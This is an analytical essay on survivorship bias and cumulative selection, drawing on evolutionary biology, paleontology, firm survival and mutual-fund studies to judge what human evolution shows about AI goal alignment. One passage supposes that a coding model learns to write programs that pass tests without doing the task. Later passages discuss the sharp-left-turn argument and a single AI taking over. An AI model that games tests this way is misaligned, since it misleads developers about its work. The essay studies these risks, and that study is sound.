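A single round of rejection sorts candidates that already exist. Repeated selection with inheritance alters what comes into existence. An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s helps to separate the two effects. Let $z$ be any measurable trait of the members of a group, and let $w$ be the number of successors that each member leaves, divided by the group's average. A successor can be an offspring or the same individual, if it is still there. The change in the group's average is then

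$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The covariance is positive if members with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term is the average difference between a member and its successors, weighted by the number of successors each member leaves.

In the earlier example, two of ten model versions have the intended goal. Let $z$ be 1 for versions with the goal and 0 for the rest. Discarding seven of the bad versions raises the average of $z$ from 0.20 to 0.67. No version has changed, so the covariance accounts for the whole increase of 0.47. If the developer instead keeps all ten and further training gives the goal to five that lacked it, the average rises to 0.70. Every version has exactly one successor, so the covariance is zero and the whole increase of 0.50 comes from change within the versions.

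However, the equation describes only one step at a time, and cumulative selection takes several. In the two-mutation example, the spread of the first mutation adds to the covariance, while the arrival of the second counts as a difference between parents and offspring. That difference would hardly ever have arisen if the first mutation had not already spread. To distinguish cumulative selection from repeated sorting, we therefore have to know whether each round starts from the survivors of the last. Breeders can measure this with the breeder's equation by comparing selected parents with their offspring.

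### What counts as a failed attempt

Natural selection only sorts animals within a generation, but its effects accumulate across generations. For example, when common terns that navigate poorly die early, their deaths only change which birds of that generation are left. But if navigational skill is heritable, those deaths will also make the next generation of chicks better navigators.

The biologist's objection is therefore partly right. A tern that gets lost and dies isn't a failed attempt in the sense that a discarded model is, because such deaths are part of how natural selection produces good navigators. Counting dead terns would not tell us how often the process works. But a whole population can be a failed attempt. Suppose that 100 isolated populations face the same conditions, and that a drive favored by selection evolves in 40 of them. All 40 survive, but 50 of the other 60 die out.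 Someone who studies the 50 survivors will find the drive in 80% of them, although the process produced it in only 40% of the original populations. Survivorship bias therefore applies when we count populations instead of individuals. Humans belong to a surviving lineage, which complicates the dispute over what their evolution can teach us about AI.

Bankruptcy works like the classroom if nobody imitates the survivors. Suppose that 20% of new firms pursue profit single-mindedly, and that founders ignore which earlier firms lasted. Bankruptcies might raise that share to 90% among old firms, but the next hundred new firms would still include only about 20 of this kind. The effect of bankruptcy can then be separated from whatever leads founders to run their firms as they do. If founders copy the survivors, bankruptcy becomes part of a cumulative process that also changes the mix of new firms.

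Gradient training doesn't fit the classroom example, because it calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, and each adjustment starts from the weights that the previous one left. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes evolution, in which successful variants reproduce, from trial-and-error learning, in which a central mechanism retains them. When an animal learns by trial and error, something in its brain registers the good result and produces similar behaviour later. Reinforcement learning resembles trial-and-error learning, because one continuing set of weights retains whatever earned a high score.

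Sober's argument therefore has little force against the claim that training gives a model its goals. A half-trained model already exists, and if developers had rewarded something different from that point on, it could have ended up with different goals while clearly remaining the same network. An estimate of how often training instills the intended goals should include discarded versions of the model in its denominator, but not the poor answers a model gave along the way, because correcting those answers is how training works.

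Training shapes goals, but not necessarily faithfully. Cumulative processes build on whatever is useful at the time, which can bring an unwanted goal within reach as easily as the intended one. Suppose a coding model learns to read the automatic tests before writing a program because they help it understand the task. This habit acts like the first mutation in a series, making the model much more likely to discover that a program can pass the tests without doing the task. If such programs also earn a high score, training will reinforce writing them.

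A final release audit is the clearest case of sorting. Witteveen gives the example of Rose, who chooses only blue-eyed partners. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but Thom, her current partner, had blue eyes before she met him. Similarly, a model entering an audit already has whatever goals training gave it, and the audit only determines whether it is released. The Negative View holds in this case without any assumption about parents or origins.

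The audit only sorts models as long as its results don't influence the next model. If developers respond to a failure by changing the training data, and keep the changes that lead to a pass, they are selecting among training methods, and each new method retains most of the last one. The audit then helps determine what the developers make, for better or worse. The failed versions still count as attempts, but they came from different methods, so the success rate across all attempts is not the base rate of the method that produced the released model.

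## Evolved organisms, where most failures left no record

If each population counts as one attempt, an estimate of how often natural selection instills a faithful drive has to include the populations that died out, and nobody can list those for most of the history of life.

Most species are extinct. Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, point out that most species last only a few million years in the fossil record. Their main example is an imaginary group of animals that began as one species 500 million years ago and has 10,000 species today, with the average species lasting 2 million years. At those rates, the group will have lost roughly 450,000 species, about 45 for every one alive today.

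Many extinct species also left no fossils. Small animals without hard parts rarely fossilize. *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* (Budd and Mann, 2020) gives flatworms as an example of an extremely hard group to preserve. Even a good fossil shows an animal's shape much better than its behaviour, so it is poor evidence of what the animal pursued.

Even many studies of living populations leave out early deaths, because biologists often measure a trait in adults that individuals who died young never developed. This gap is the easiest to correct, and biologists have worked out when it matters.

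### The invisible fraction

In 1988 the biologist Alan Grafen called the individuals that die before a trait appears the "invisible fraction". Suppose we want to know whether selection favours large flowers. We can count the seeds that large-flowered and small-flowered plants produce, but only among plants that lived long enough to flower. If whatever makes flowers large also kills seedlings, the count will not include those deaths.

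Weis (2017), in *Detecting the "invisible fraction" bias in resurrection experiments*, describes a three-year field experiment on the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*, in which Mojica and Kelly planted seedlings from one line bred for large flowers and another bred for small ones. Among the plants that reached adulthood, the large-flowered line produced twice as many seeds, in agreement with earlier studies of wild plants. But its seedlings had died at ten times the rate. Morrissey explains in the lecture *Phenotypic selection* that many large-flowered plants did not mature fast enough to flower.

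Whether large flowers pay overall depends on how many seedlings died. If a share $m$ of the small-flowered seedlings die, then $10m$ of the large-flowered ones do, and the two lines leave equal numbers of seeds when

$$2(1-10m)=1-m$$

If more than about 5.3% of small-flowered seedlings die, selection works against large flowers, even though a study of adults would find selection for them.

Survivorship bias could also distort how we judge a drive. Suppose a strong urge to explore kills many young animals, while the survivors use what they have learned to raise more offspring. Someone who studied only the adults would conclude that the urge serves fitness well.

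Weis was concerned with frozen seeds. Botanists have stored seeds from 61 North American plant species so that later researchers can grow them beside their descendants and measure how the plants have evolved. If some seeds die in storage, the revived plants may not be typical of their generation. Let $y$ be a seed trait that affects survival in storage, and let $z$ be an adult trait such as flowering date, with both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The error in the average of $z$ is then

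$$\bar z_t-\bar z_0=G_{zy}\,\beta_y$$

Here $\bar z_0$ is the average the whole generation would have had, and $\bar z_t$ is the average among the survivors. $G_{zy}$ is the genetic covariance between the two traits, and $\beta_y$ measures how strongly survival depends on $y$.

The error is about 2 standard deviations in the worst case that Weis considers, where 95% of the seeds die, $y$ alone determines which ones, and the two traits have a perfect genetic correlation. But the number of deaths is a poor guide to the size of the error. When only half the seeds die, $\beta_y$ is about 0.80 if $y$ almost completely determines which ones, and about 0.05 if most of the deaths have other causes.

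Sometimes the filter barely biases the average result. *Investigating a Potential Bias in Resurrection Experiments to Measure Adaptive Evolution* reports an experiment in which 26% of the seeds died, but simulations based on the data put the average error in flowering time at only 0.04 days. Single simulations were off by as much as 3.6 days, so chance mattered more than bias. A filter also leaves the difference between two generations' averages correct if it removes the same lowest-ranking share of each generation and so raises both averages by the same amount.

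Researchers can use relatives to correct the error. A dead seedling never flowers, but its siblings may, and they share many of its genes. If the families with the largest flowers also lose the most seedlings, the seedlings that died were probably not typical. Mittell and Morrissey (2024), in *The missing fraction problem as an episodes of selection problem*, describe two ways to correct the estimates. Researchers can measure the early traits that affect survival or, if they don't know those traits, use the genetic association between early survival and the later trait. Mittell and Morrissey think the problem is probably widespread in the wild, although few researchers have looked for it. Neither method can recover much about a lineage that left no close relatives.

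### The push of the past

Extinction distorts the history of whole groups of species too. Many groups seem to have started with a burst of new species and then slowed down. Researchers have proposed special causes for the largest bursts, including the cooling of the Earth and bombardment by cosmic rays. Budd and Mann showed in 2018 that surviving groups tend to start with a burst even if the rates at which species form and go extinct never change. Sean Nee and colleagues had earlier named this effect "the push of the past".

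In the model, each species splits in two at a rate $\lambda$ and dies out at a rate $\mu$. The probability that a group starting from one species still exists after a time $t$ is

$$s_t=\frac{\lambda-\mu}{\lambda-\mu e^{-(\lambda-\mu)t}}$$

In the example with 10,000 living species, $\lambda$ is 0.5107 and $\mu$ is 0.5 per million years, so the number of species grows at a net rate of only 0.0107. Half of all groups with these rates die out within about 2 million years, and only 2.1% last for 500 million.

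The few that last tend to have had a lucky start. A new group has only one species, and if that species dies out, the group is gone. If it splits first, either of the two resulting species can carry the group on, which nearly doubles the group's chance of survival. Groups that split early are therefore almost twice as common among survivors as among all groups. For a group that survives to the present, a time $T$ after its origin, the apparent rate of splitting at the start is

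$$R_0=(2-s_T)\lambda\approx 2\lambda$$

A surviving group's apparent extinction rate starts at zero, because the group cannot have lost its only species. In the example, a survivor therefore seems to diversify at about 1 per million years at first, nearly 100 times the true net rate. The apparent diversification rate falls as the group grows, because a few extinctions can no longer wipe it out.

Without the lucky start, steady growth at the net rate would have produced only about 210 species. A higher extinction rate makes the survivors look even more vigorous, because a group then needs a faster start to avoid dying out.

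Budd and Mann found a close match in earlier research on placental mammals. Its best-fitting rates were 0.7 for splitting and 0.6 for extinction, so the push of the past predicts a decline from 1.4 to 0.1 over 5 to 10 million years, much like the slowdown in the data. But extinction rates are hard to estimate, and the prediction is only an average. In the 500-million-year example, a survivor's initial rate could easily be anything from zero to 3. The model also can't rule out a special cause for a particular burst. In their 2020 paper, Budd and Mann conclude that the fossils of the Cambrian explosion, when many of the main animal groups appear, probably record a real expansion.

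That later paper also distinguishes survivorship bias from the bias of choosing unusually large groups to study. Both can affect arguments about human evolution, since humans have survived, and people often discuss them because there are so many of them.

### The argument from human evolution

Alignment researchers disagree about whether human evolution is an example of failure or success. Nate Soares used it to argue that an AI's good behaviour may not last. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between Jacob Cannell and a writer who uses the pseudonym TekhneMakre, quotes the central passage. Natural selection favoured apes with high inclusive genetic fitness, but apes could not reason about fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Humans can reason about fitness, yet they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes,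 and they invented condoms.

Soares expects something similar to happen with AI in what he calls a "sharp left turn". A system's abilities would suddenly extend to many new situations, but the alignment its developers had observed would not.

How much survivorship bias affects this argument depends on what the example is used to show. In the discussion under Cannell's original post, one commenter distinguished the claim that a mind *need not* want what its training rewarded from claims about how often training fails catastrophically. One example is enough to show that a mismatch is possible, however many lineages have disappeared. The missing lineages might even strengthen that conclusion. If species die out when their drives stray too far from fitness, the survivors should be better aligned than average, yet humans are among the survivors and still use contraception. Estimating a failure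 rate, however, requires knowing the total number of cases, and human evolution is only one case.

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) argues that evolution succeeded with humans. There are more than 10,000 times as many copies of human genes as of a typical great ape species' genes. Cannell doesn't think it matters that many people have no children, because in many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection works through the failure of the rest.

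In the dialogue, Cannell defines $B(W)$ as how good the world $W$ is by the standards of human brains, and $E(W)$ as how good it is for human genetic fitness. Cannell argues that for about 10,000 years people have mostly reshaped the world to increase $B$, and $E$ has risen enormously, so any mismatch between the two must have had little effect so far.

### What the missing ruins can show

Cannell recognizes that our own survival is biased evidence, because even if most intelligent species had failed, only the survivors would be around to discuss it. But he argues that if intelligence often made species stop reproducing, we should expect to find traces of the failures, such as intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out or the ruins of cities built by relatives of elephants. As far as he knows, we haven't found any.

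Cannell is right to look for evidence that wasn't filtered by our own survival. The strength of the evidence from missing ruins depends on how many technological species arose before us and whether we would have recognized the ruins of those that failed. The table uses invented numbers to compare failure rates of 10% and 90%.

| Earlier technological species | Chance that a failed one left ruins we would recognize | Chance of finding no ruins if 10% fail | Chance of finding no ruins if 90% fail | How far finding none favours the 10% rate |
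|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 0.25% | About 240 to 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 91% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 to 1 |
| None | Any | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

Cannell's inference is strong only in the first row, and we have reason to doubt that we are in it. If ten technological species had arisen before us and only 10% had failed, about nine should have prospered, and we would expect to see them or their even larger remains. No other technological species is alive today, and we have found no such remains, which suggests that few or none arose. If so, the missing ruins are weak evidence about the failure rate.

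Another comment on Cannell's post lists three possible explanations for the missing ruins: misalignment is rare, intelligence is rare, or intelligent species usually move beyond biology, so that there is only one such transition, which is ours. The commenter favours a combination of the last two.

Ruins might also decay, or be too scarce for anyone to find. Archaeologists have a milder version of this problem when they study whether human hunters wiped out Australia's giant animals. The Conversation's *Hunting or climate change megafauna extinction debate narrows* describes an analysis by Surovell and Grund, who found that evidence of killing should be rare in Australia even if hunting did cause the extinctions, so failing to find it doesn't test whether hunting was the cause. Those animals disappeared within roughly the last 50,000 years. The last dinosaurs other than birds died out 66 million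 years ago, so any ruins they left would be more than 1,000 times as old as evidence of those hunts.

Cannell expects this kind of failure around the time a species first develops technology, so a species that failed this way would also have had little time to build. A civilization that lasted 10,000 years could easily be missing from even a good fossil record.

Budd and Mann tested how quickly early animals entered the fossil record, using five nested groups. Each group must have arisen no later than the groups within it, and their first fossils appear in that order, about 10 million years apart. In simulations, that order became very unlikely if the typical delay between a group's origin and its first fossil exceeded about 10 million years. That delay is short compared with the more than 500 million years that animals have existed, but it is a thousand times as long as the imagined civilization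 lasted. A similar check on ruins would require an earlier civilization known from some other source.

A species that mined and burned fuel on our scale might leave unusual chemistry in the rocks, which could last longer than its buildings. Recent failures would also be easier to find. Course notes from the University of Maryland include Neanderthals and Denisovans among the losses of the last ice age, and both left remains. But we often can't tell from remains why a species died out. The ruins of a species that lost interest in having children might look much like those of a species killed by disease.

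The missing ruins are therefore good evidence against a history in which many technological species arose recently and most failed. They are much weaker evidence about species in the distant past, and weaker still about what would happen if more species became intelligent. Cannell adds in a footnote that successful species would probably run many simulations of their history, which would make observers like us more likely in worlds where alignment succeeds. That argument depends on assumptions about simulations rather than on the fossil record.

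### Whether numbers are the right measure

TekhneMakre objected that Cannell's measure of success made misalignment impossible by definition, because Cannell was taking the most extreme result of a search and then declaring it to be what the search was for. Cannell replied that his measure does allow failure, because a species could become intelligent and promptly die out.

A species could fail his standard, but it would then have no members left to apply it. Humans would therefore count as a success however little they cared about their genes. Applying the standard to humans is like repeating a developer's test on a model the developer chose because it passed that test.

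TekhneMakre also denied that natural selection aims at large numbers. A gene spreads within a species if its carriers leave more offspring than other members do, even if it harms the species as a whole. Suppose carriers always have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene's spread gradually halves the number of offspring everyone has. The gene will keep spreading because carriers still do better than non-carriers. Once every animal carries it, each will have only about 53% as many offspring as before ($1.05\times0.5$), and the species may die out. Selection would eliminate a gene with the opposite effects, even though it would help everyone.

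TekhneMakre acknowledged that selection comes closer to favouring sheer numbers while a species still has room to grow. Cannell replied that selection also acts between populations and species, so it can favour defences against genes that spread while harming everyone else. TekhneMakre accepted that such selection exists but considered it far weaker than selection within a species.

If TekhneMakre is right, extinction isn't a reliable sign that the goals of a species' members were a poor match for what selection favoured. A species might die out because selection within it worked as usual. Counting extinct species would then improve an estimate of how often species prosper, but not necessarily of how often their members' goals match what selection favoured.

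A further objection was that human numbers might be a side effect of pursuing something else. Technology gives people power, which is useful for almost any goal and also leads to more people. TekhneMakre argued that to learn what people want, we should look at what they do when they have a choice. Few men are keen to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise children avoid having them. Cannell pointed to men who go to great lengths, sometimes committing crimes, to father children through sperm donation. TekhneMakre agreed that they count, but thought they were very rare.

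TekhneMakre expected humans to score very low on genetic fitness once they have more power, and described the present abundance as temporary. Cannell called this argument circular because it assumes the failure it is supposed to prove. TekhneMakre answered that people's stated intentions already exist and are evidence about what they will do. Some people, including TekhneMakre, hope to end dependence on DNA altogether.

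Cannell is right that predicting a failure is different from observing one. But if a species' large population is a side effect of its capability, it is weak evidence of what its members want. A lineage could survive because its members were capable, whatever their goals. Survivorship bias would then be a serious problem for anyone who infers goals from success.

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution, though not for Cannell's reasons. The reason was that evolution has no preferences about the long-run future, so it has no values for humans to violate. TekhneMakre proposed calling an agent "selection-misaligned" if it pursues something other than what the process that made it selected for, and "values-misaligned" if its pursuits override the goals of another agent that made it. On these definitions, humans can be selection-misaligned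 with the evolution of their own lineage, but not values-misaligned.

TekhneMakre thought the original argument still held in this form, because the criteria developers use to select an AI need not become the AI's goals. The terms also correspond to the two kinds of goal-fidelity, fidelity to a selection criterion and fidelity to a designer's intention. Evolution can provide examples only of the first.

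### Whether fitness was ever the target

Others in the debate doubt that selection targets fitness at all. They see fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours particular traits.

Suppose a breeder likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for pale colour, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder keeps all of the first group, 75% of the second and half of the third. Among the moths that breed, the pale variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder was selecting for pale moths. We could calculate the variant's fitness from these figures, but it would only describe how strong that selection was. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) similarly argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four definitions, including inclusive fitness.

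Selection can even reverse which trait it favours. Bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote can kill their competitors. Once every survivor has the antidote, producing the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that stop. When the toxin has gone, producing the antidote wastes energy too, so it also disappears. Bacteria that produce both then have the advantage again.

On this view, we should ask whether people still have the drives that selection favoured, and mostly they do. Many people want children and work hard to raise them. Contraception is weak evidence of a sudden break from these drives, because parents limited their families long before modern methods existed, sometimes by infanticide. People seem to have always weighed children against other things they wanted.

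Critics reply that unchanged drives can still lead to very new behaviour. Hunger leads fairly directly to eating, but people have to work out how to act on curiosity or the fear of death. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people with much the same drives as their ancestors eventually eradicated smallpox. An AI could likewise keep the drives it acquired in training and still act in ways its developers had never seen.

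If selection targets particular traits, we can divide the survivorship problem into smaller ones by asking how often each drive evolved in populations where selection favoured it. To count how often parental care evolved, for example, we would not need to know how a dinosaur civilization would have turned out. Extinct populations would still be missing, but biologists could compare many living species, and in breeding experiments they can count every line.

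### Whether the comparison carries over to AI

Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that human evolution differs too much from AI training for its results to carry over. Evolution shaped how the brain learns, but each person then learns from experience over a lifetime. Soares treats ancestral humans as a system in training and modern humans as the same system after release, while Pope regards them as two separate training runs. Someone born today has never learned from life in the ancestral environment, so their behaviour doesn't show what happens when a trained system meets new conditions.

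Pope agrees that human values have diverged from inclusive genetic fitness, but attributes this to evolution's unusual two-level process. In most animals, what an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over. By Pope's estimate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one update per generation. If culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through genes. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture could pass learning between generations.

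Pope sees no reason to expect the same sudden jump in abilities or the same divergence of goals in AI training, because AI developers don't put nearly all of their computing power into short-lived learners and then delete what each one has learned. If he is right, even a complete record of every extinct lineage would be of almost no use for estimating the base rate for AI training. This would weaken Cannell's optimism as much as Soares's warning.

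Cannell thinks the comparison carries over to the technology industry as a whole, where many designs compete and successful ideas spread. He expects a population of AIs to be better aligned than its worst members, just as humanity has flourished although many people leave no descendants. This reassurance depends on no single AI becoming dominant. Cannell compares a dominant AI to a medieval person who takes over the world by magic, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by genetic fitness. He considers the remaining risk of disaster high. If a single AI could take over, the risk would depend on the share of individual systems with the intended goal, which can't be inferred from the success of a whole species.

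## Firms and investment funds, where exits can be counted

Failed businesses leave much better records than extinct species. Courts record bankruptcies, census offices track factory closures, and some databases keep the returns of defunct investment funds. Economists can therefore often compare the survivors with all the firms or funds that started. Since the 1950s, they have argued about whether surviving firms really pursue profit.

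### Survival and the profit motive

Economic theory usually assumes that firms maximize profit. In the textbook version, a firm expands output until the cost of one more unit equals the revenue it brings. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on full costs. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) describes the controversy this set off among economists. One reply was that competition removes firms that stray too far from the profitable choice, whatever their managers are thinking.

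Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a firm survives if it makes positive profits, even if it doesn't maximize them. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, possibly by luck. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they look far-sighted even though none of them knew where the petrol was.

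An example Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel shows how long luck can last. Two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players' heirs continued the game. The probability that a pair is still playing after $n$ tosses is roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which gives slightly lower figures of about 80 and 8 pairs.

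Alchian concluded that we can't rule out luck as the reason for a firm's long survival until we know how many firms started and how large and frequent their gambles were. He even suggested that there might be fewer old firms than luck alone would produce.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, drew a stronger conclusion from the same idea, that economists can treat firms "as if" they maximized expected returns. He argued that firms whose behaviour happens to match profit maximization will prosper and expand, while others lose resources. He gave little weight to managers' own explanations, and compared asking for them to asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

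The comparison is apt, but it doesn't settle whether firms have profit as a goal. A firm can behave as if it maximized profit because its founder happened to choose a good pricing rule, and it may keep the rule after the rule stops being profitable. Alchian described a case in which the average firm adapts although no single firm does. Wages rise, and every employer surveyed reports that it has not changed its workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up with fewer workers for each machine. In the Price equation, this whole change falls under the covariance term, which measures selection.

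### Selection needs habits that last

Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that firms have nothing like genes to keep their behaviour stable. Managers can deliberately change what their firms do and the market they work in. She also argued that competition is strong enough to remove weak firms only because people want profits and keep starting firms to get them. If so, Alchian's argument still depends on an assumption about motives.

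Sidney Winter made the problem of inheritance more precise in the 1960s. Friedman had allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from habit, chance or anything else, but the source matters. Suppose half of all firms make the profitable choice this year, and a firm doubles in size if it does so and halves if it doesn't. If firms keep their routines, those with the profitable one will make up 80% of the industry after one year and 94% after two. If every firm chooses afresh each year by tossing a coin, this year's winners will be larger next year, but only half of them will make the profitable choice again, so their growth won't make that choice more common.

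Alchian proposed imitation as the counterpart of heredity. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and their imperfect copies supply new variation. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, are more doubtful and call the comparison with biology "simply opaque" on genetic transmission. They mostly leave copying out of their own models, which describe how wealth moves from some decision rules to others.

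Even lasting routines may not be enough, because the most profitable routine can depend on market conditions. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that grow by reinvesting their earnings. In the model, profit-maximizers drive out equally patient owners whose firms consistently earn less. But as firms grow, their output changes prices, and the new prices change which firms are most profitable. The economy can cycle forever without reaching the state that standard theory predicts for a market of profit-maximizers.

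Where firms have market power, profit-maximizers may not be the best survivors. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* showed that a firm can gain an advantage by giving up some profit to hurt its rivals more. For instance, a firm that gives up \$1 million to cost each rival \$2 million becomes poorer, but gains \$1 million relative to each of them.

### Why firms that maximize payouts eventually fail

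These models leave out bad luck, which can bankrupt a well-run firm. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, included it and reached nearly the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. In their model, a firm earns a random amount in each period and goes bankrupt if its capital falls to zero. They define profit as the firm's expected total payouts, with later payouts discounted at the market interest rate.

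Money kept in the firm protects it from bankruptcy but does not reach its owners. The protection matters less as the firm grows richer, and above some level of capital, $b^*$, keeping another dollar adds less than a dollar to the value of future payouts. A firm that maximizes payouts therefore pays nothing while its capital is below $b^*$ and pays out everything above that level. Because its capital never exceeds $b^*$, a long enough run of losses will ruin it, and given unlimited time such a run is certain to happen.

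A firm that pays out less can grow until losses are unlikely to ruin it. If it earns $m$ a year on average with variance $s$, starts with capital $y$, and pays out a constant $w$ that is less than $m$, the probability that it never fails is

$$1-e^{-2(m-w)y/s}$$

Suppose two firms each earn \$10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of \$30 million, and the interest rate is 5%. In the model, the payout-maximizer's ceiling is about \$120 million, and if it starts there, it lasts 48 years on average. The other firm, which also starts with \$120 million but pays out a steady \$8 million a year, has a 41% chance of lasting forever.

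Investors might refuse to fund the steady firm, since its expected payouts are worth about \$126 million today, compared with \$200 million for the payout-maximizer. But investors in the steady firm would still get back more than they put in. Dutta and Radner show that if the best available projects differ in quality, entrepreneurs with better ones can offer investors the market return without maximizing payouts. As new firms keep arriving, those that can last forever accumulate while the number of payout-maximizers levels off, so the payout-maximizers' share of surviving firms falls toward zero.

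That could take a very long time. If 90 payout-maximizers and 10 steady firms with the numbers above start every year, the payout-maximizers will remain in the majority for more than 900 years. The result fails if anyone can instantly copy the most productive firm without limit, because investors would then fund only payout-maximizers. The model also leaves out takeovers, which might remove managers who hoard cash.

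Still, the model shows that a filter can lower the share of firms with the intended goal. If investors want payouts, the firms that serve them best go bankrupt more often than cautious firms do. The intended goal is then less common among survivors than among all firms, and a firm's great age is mild evidence that it was pursuing something else.

### When markets favour accurate beliefs

Economists have proved more encouraging results about traders, although these concern what traders believe rather than what they want. Imagine a market in which people buy claims that pay \$1 if it rains tomorrow and others that pay \$1 if it stays dry. Each trader saves some share of their wealth and divides it between the claims in proportion to how likely they think each outcome is. Both traders pay the same price for a claim, so the price cancels when we compare their wealth:

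$$\frac{W_A'}{W_B'}=\frac{W_A}{W_B}\times\frac{\sigma_A\,p_A}{\sigma_B\,p_B}$$

Here $W$ and $W'$ are a trader's wealth before and after the day, $\sigma$ is the share saved, and $p$ is the probability the trader gave to what happened. If both traders save the same share, this has the same form as Bayes' rule in odds, so wealth moves toward the trader who predicted better.

Suppose it rains on 60% of days, Ann puts the chance at 60%, and Bill puts it at 50%. If they start with equal wealth and save equally, Ann will typically have 7.5 times as much as Bill after 100 days. But if Ann saves 95% of her wealth each day and Bill saves 98%, his higher saving rate outweighs his worse forecasts, and she will have a third as much as he does.

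In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that, among traders who save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own all the wealth. But if nobody follows such a rule, traders with inaccurate beliefs can end up wealthier than those with accurate ones. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Sandroni let traders choose how much to save and found that those with accurate predictions win as long as all traders are equally patient.

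*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible outcome. In these economies, long-run survival depends only on patience and beliefs. Blume and Easley's survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) illustrates why with a trader named Bill, who is certain that it will rain on half of an endless series of days. He therefore sells his claims to wealth in any future where it rains on 60% of days, and is left with nothing when that future occurs.

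The conclusion can fail when markets are incomplete. Optimists may push the price of an asset so high that well-informed traders sensibly decide to spend more now and save less. The well-informed traders' share of wealth then dwindles, and the optimists survive. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, found that a market with a continuum of traders can also favour lucky traders with wrong beliefs over skilled ones, although prices remain efficient.

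Even in the most favourable case, the survivors are patient and well informed, but they might want the money for any purpose. A fund manager with excellent forecasts may serve clients faithfully or charge them as much as they will pay.

### Returns with and without the funds that closed

Survivorship bias is easier to measure for mutual funds. Funds that perform badly tend to close or merge with others, so a database of today's funds leaves out many of the worst records.

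Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed the larger funds that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later disappeared. When a fund merged, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received. According to Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, they found that looking only at survivors overstates performance by zero to two percentage points a year. Two other studies put the error at 0.8 and 1.4 points in ten-year samples.

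A later article with the same title, *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), found that the error grows with the length of the sample, from 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples to 1 point in samples of more than 15 years. Funds seem to close after several poor years rather than one, so a longer sample that leaves out closed funds omits more of their poor years.

Dropping closed funds raises the average return by the share of funds dropped times the gap between the survivors' average return and that of the closed funds. If 4% of funds close in a year and trail the survivors by 2 points, the error is 0.08 points. If half close over 15 years and trail by the same 2 points a year, the error is 1 point a year.

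*Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, published by the fund company Dimensional, gives a more recent estimate for actively managed US share funds between 1991 and 2020. It uses alpha, a fund's return beyond what its exposure to market risks would predict. The median alpha was −0.84% a year among surviving funds and −1.44% among all funds. Counting only the surviving funds therefore hides about 40% of the shortfall, though the median is negative either way.

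Survivorship can also distort whether past success seems to predict future success, and the direction of the distortion depends on which funds close. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, 1992) showed that it can make performance look predictable. If each year's worst performers close, the risky funds that remain will tend to have high returns in one year and again in the next, even if nobody has any skill. But if a fund closes only when its total return over two years is poor, a fund with a bad first year needs a good second one to survive, so survivors' returns appear to reverse. The 2002 article reports that, in actual data, studying only survivors weakened the evidence that good performance lasts.

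Complete records don't measure skill directly either. Suppose that every fund gains or loses 10% each year with equal probability, and closes if it loses in its first year. The survivors gain an average of 5% a year over two years, while the closed funds have a single year with a 10% loss. The true expected return is zero, but the average across all funds is a 2.5% loss because the unlucky funds close before they can recover. Giving every year of every fund equal weight brings the average back to zero.

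### Correcting productivity for plants that closed

Closures can distort averages and also estimates of how a process works. In 1996 Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes studied American factories that made telecommunications equipment during the 1970s and 1980s, when technology and deregulation were reshaping the industry. They wanted to estimate how strongly output depends on labour and capital, so that they could work out how productive each plant was beyond what its workers and machines explained.

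A plant with a lot of capital can expect larger future profits, so its owner may keep it open through a spell of low productivity that would close a smaller plant. If the productivity of both large and small plants is evenly spread between 60 and 140, but large plants close below 80 and small ones below 100, the surviving large plants will average 110 and the surviving small ones 120. Anyone who studies only the survivors will underestimate how much capital contributes to output, because the small plants that remain are unusually productive.

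Olley and Pakes developed an early and influential statistical correction for selection in firm data. They first put the closed plants back into the data for the years in which they had operated. But a plant has no output to measure after it closes, so they estimated each plant's probability of staying open and included it when predicting the next year's output. They also used a plant's investment to infer how productive its managers knew it to be, because managers who expect good years hire more workers and buy more machines.

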